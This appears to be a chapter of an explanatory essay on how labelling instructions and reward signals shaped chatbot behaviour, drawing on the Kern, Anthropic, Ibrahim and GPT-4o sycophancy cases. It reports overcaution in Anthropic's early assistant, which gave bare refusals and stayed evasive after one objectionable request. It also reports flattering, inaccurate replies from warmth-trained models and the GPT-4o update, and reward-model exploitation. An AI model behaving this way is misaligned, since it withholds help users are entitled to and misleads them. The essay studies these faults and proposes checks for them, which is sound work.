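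Kern and colleagues call the differences between versions of the labeling task considerable, which is fair for the labels, since layout alone changed the share of tweets labeled offensive by seven percentage points. The models' accuracy varied by only two or three points, and models did no better on test labels from their own version than on labels from the others. On a second measure, the version used for the test labels mattered more than the version used for the training labels. A model's published score therefore depends partly on the instructions and layout used to label its test data.

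The agreement scores suggest which differences between versions carried over into the trained models. For hate speech, the majority labels from any two versions had an alpha of 0.48 to 0.60, but the predictions of the models trained on those versions agreed at 0.75 to 0.84. Much of the disagreement between small groups of annotators was probably random, and training on thousands of labels averaged it out. For offensive language, the models from versions 2 to 5 agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, but with the version 1 model at 0.68 to 0.75. Version 1's single screen seems to have shifted the labels consistently in one direction, and the model learned that shift.

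No two groups used the same version, so the study can't measure how much two models would differ by chance. No version proved best. Kern and colleagues suggest using several layouts within a project, which would stop one layout's bias from affecting every label. The definitions were the same in every version, so the Balagopalan study is better evidence about the effect of the question. In that study, models trained on feature labels found more violations than those trained on verdicts.

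### Evasive replies at Anthropic

Anthropic's early assistant is the clearest known case of labelling instructions changing how a chatbot behaves. At one stage, many versions of the model gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Later versions often gave replies such as "I can't answer that", and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request.

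Bai, Jones and colleagues trace the problem to the task in which crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply. The labels taught the reward model what to avoid, but after the opening exchange they included hardly any examples of a good answer to a harmful request. The language model could score highly just by refusing, which is much easier to learn than giving a thoughtful explanation.

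For the fake text from the user's mother, annotators who were asked only about harm had to guess between the bare refusal and the honest alternative, so the gap between the two replies' scores is about 0. If the instructions add that the less evasive of two harmless replies is better, and 90% of annotators then choose the alternative, it leads by 2.20 and training favors it.

Bai, Jones and colleagues first partly solved the problem without changing the labels, by using ordinary requests for help more often during training. They also planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply instead of the worst.

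Bai, Kadavath and colleagues report that the model they later trained with a grader and written principles was "virtually never evasive". Too much training could make it overly harsh, or make it add stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative messages. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive replies. This seemed to help, though they judged the improvement by impression. Other developers have reduced the incentive for evasiveness by collecting separate labels for helpfulness and safety.

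Most of the evasiveness can reasonably be attributed to the annotators' instructions. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues say that crowdworkers rewarded it, although their paper is inconsistent about which reply workers chose. According to the main text, they chose the more harmless one, but according to a footnote and the earlier paper, they chose the more harmful one. The mix of training data also contributed, since changing it helped without any new harm labels. User feedback played no part, because crowdworkers supplied the human labels. The later improvement is harder to credit to better wording, because Anthropic changed the labeller, the criteria and the first stage of training together.

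### Models trained to sound warm

The earlier example of a warmth instruction that reduces accuracy was hypothetical. In a study published in *Nature* in April 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warm and counted their mistakes. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, had GPT-4o make them warmer while preserving the meaning and facts, and trained the models to imitate the rewritten replies.

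The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. Before the training, error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tests. The warm models made more errors on every test, and the difference was larger when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief.

| What the user's message contained | Additional errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
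|---|---|
| The question only | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |

The paper's summary reports increases in error rate of 10 to 30 percentage points, well above the average of 7.4 for plain questions. Even that average is substantial, as errors rose by about 60% on average across the tests relative to the original error rates. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a warm model that, when asked whether coughing can prevent a heart attack, might reply that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

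Warmth itself is the most likely cause of the increase in errors. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase only to 7.0 points. Prompting models to be warm, without training them, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. However, the researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals, so GPT-4o may have softened some facts in the training data without anyone noticing.

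The researchers didn't train on annotators' preferences or user feedback, so neither explains any of the increase. They raise the possibility that human raters reward warmth over correctness in ordinary preference training. The result bears more directly on annotators who write replies for a model to imitate. "Make it warmer but keep the facts the same" is a natural instruction to give them. GPT-4o received much the same instruction, and the trained models still became less accurate.

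### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and started withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

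Changing the weights given to different signals can reverse a result even when the labels stay the same. Suppose the primary signal puts an honest reply 0.8 points ahead of a flattering one, and the user signal puts the flattering reply 1.2 points ahead. If the primary signal has a weight of 80% and the user signal 20%, the honest reply wins by 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.40 points, but with equal weights it loses by 0.20.

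A user's thumbs-up is effectively a label given without instructions. One user may click it because a reply was correct, and another because it was flattering. Nobody asks them to consider whether the advice will still seem good a month later. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies.

The system prompt, text that a developer places before every conversation, may also have contributed. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reports that a hacker claimed to have extracted it. According to the hacker, the original prompt included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", while the revised one included a warning against "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI hadn't confirmed that wording as of Goldman's report, but Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites an OpenAI model designer who said the update had launched with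 a system message that had unintended effects.

OpenAI therefore attributes the problem to user feedback and the balance between signals. It didn't blame annotators' instructions in either of its statements, and its written standard already discouraged sycophancy. But OpenAI doesn't explain what the primary signal consisted of, so annotators' labels may previously have helped limit flattery. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and hadn't arranged independent verification. Without those details, outsiders can't determine how much each cause contributed.

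### Checks on a trained model

The most direct way to find a fault in the instructions is to have separate groups label the same items under two versions, train a reward model on each set of labels, and compare the models' scores. Developers should also train a third model on a second batch of labels from one of the versions, so that they can compare two models trained under the same instructions, which the Kern study did not do. If models from different versions disagree more than models from the same version, the instructions probably made a difference, and the designers should read the replies that the models rank differently.

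Another check takes fewer resources because it needs only one reward model. Designers take a reply, change one quality at a time and record how the score changes. Suppose a sympathetic opening raises the score by 1.5 and a factual mistake lowers it by 1.0. If the effects simply add up, a sympathetic reply with a mistake scores 0.5 higher than the plain, correct one, and training will favour it. Bai, Jones and colleagues found a similar fault using a hand-written pair of replies. Their reward model scored a detailed but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections much higher than an honest "I don't know".

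They also divided their comparisons into halves and trained a separate reward model on each. As they trained a language model to score well on one reward model, its scores from the other at first kept up but then lagged behind, a sign that the language model was exploiting quirks of the first. However, annotators followed the same instructions for both halves, so a bias they all shared would raise both scores. Using a different version of the instructions for each half would make such a bias easier to detect.

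Tests of the finished model can miss the same problems as the training labels. Anthropic had originally asked only about harm, which favored evasive replies. *Constitutional AI* told testers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Under this instruction, the harmlessness scores of a model trained on the old labels fell in the later stages of training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. A different group of workers did the new tests, which may explain some of the contrast with earlier results. Still, testing snapshots from several stages of training under a revised question is useful for finding out what the old question rewarded.

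Developers also need to test models in situations where a fault is likely to appear. The warm models in the Oxford study did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests at similar rates. The differences were much larger when a factual question included a sad remark or a false belief. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025. Some of its expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but the company released it because users in a small trial liked it. It has since promised to block launches over such concerns even when user trials look good.

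Once a check turns up a bad reply, developers can compare it with a better one at each step to find where the preference went wrong.

| What they find | Likely source of the fault | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Careful annotators who follow the instructions choose the bad reply | The instructions | Reword them and relabel the affected items |
| Careful annotators choose the good reply, but the dataset ranks the bad one higher | Careless work or the rule for combining answers | Check individual annotators and recombine the original votes |
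| The dataset ranks the good reply higher, but the reward model doesn't | Too few similar comparisons, or a misleading pattern in them | Add comparisons that separate the two qualities |
| The reward model scores the good reply higher, but the language model still writes the bad one | Other reward signals, their weights, the example replies or the system prompt | Change one at a time and test again |
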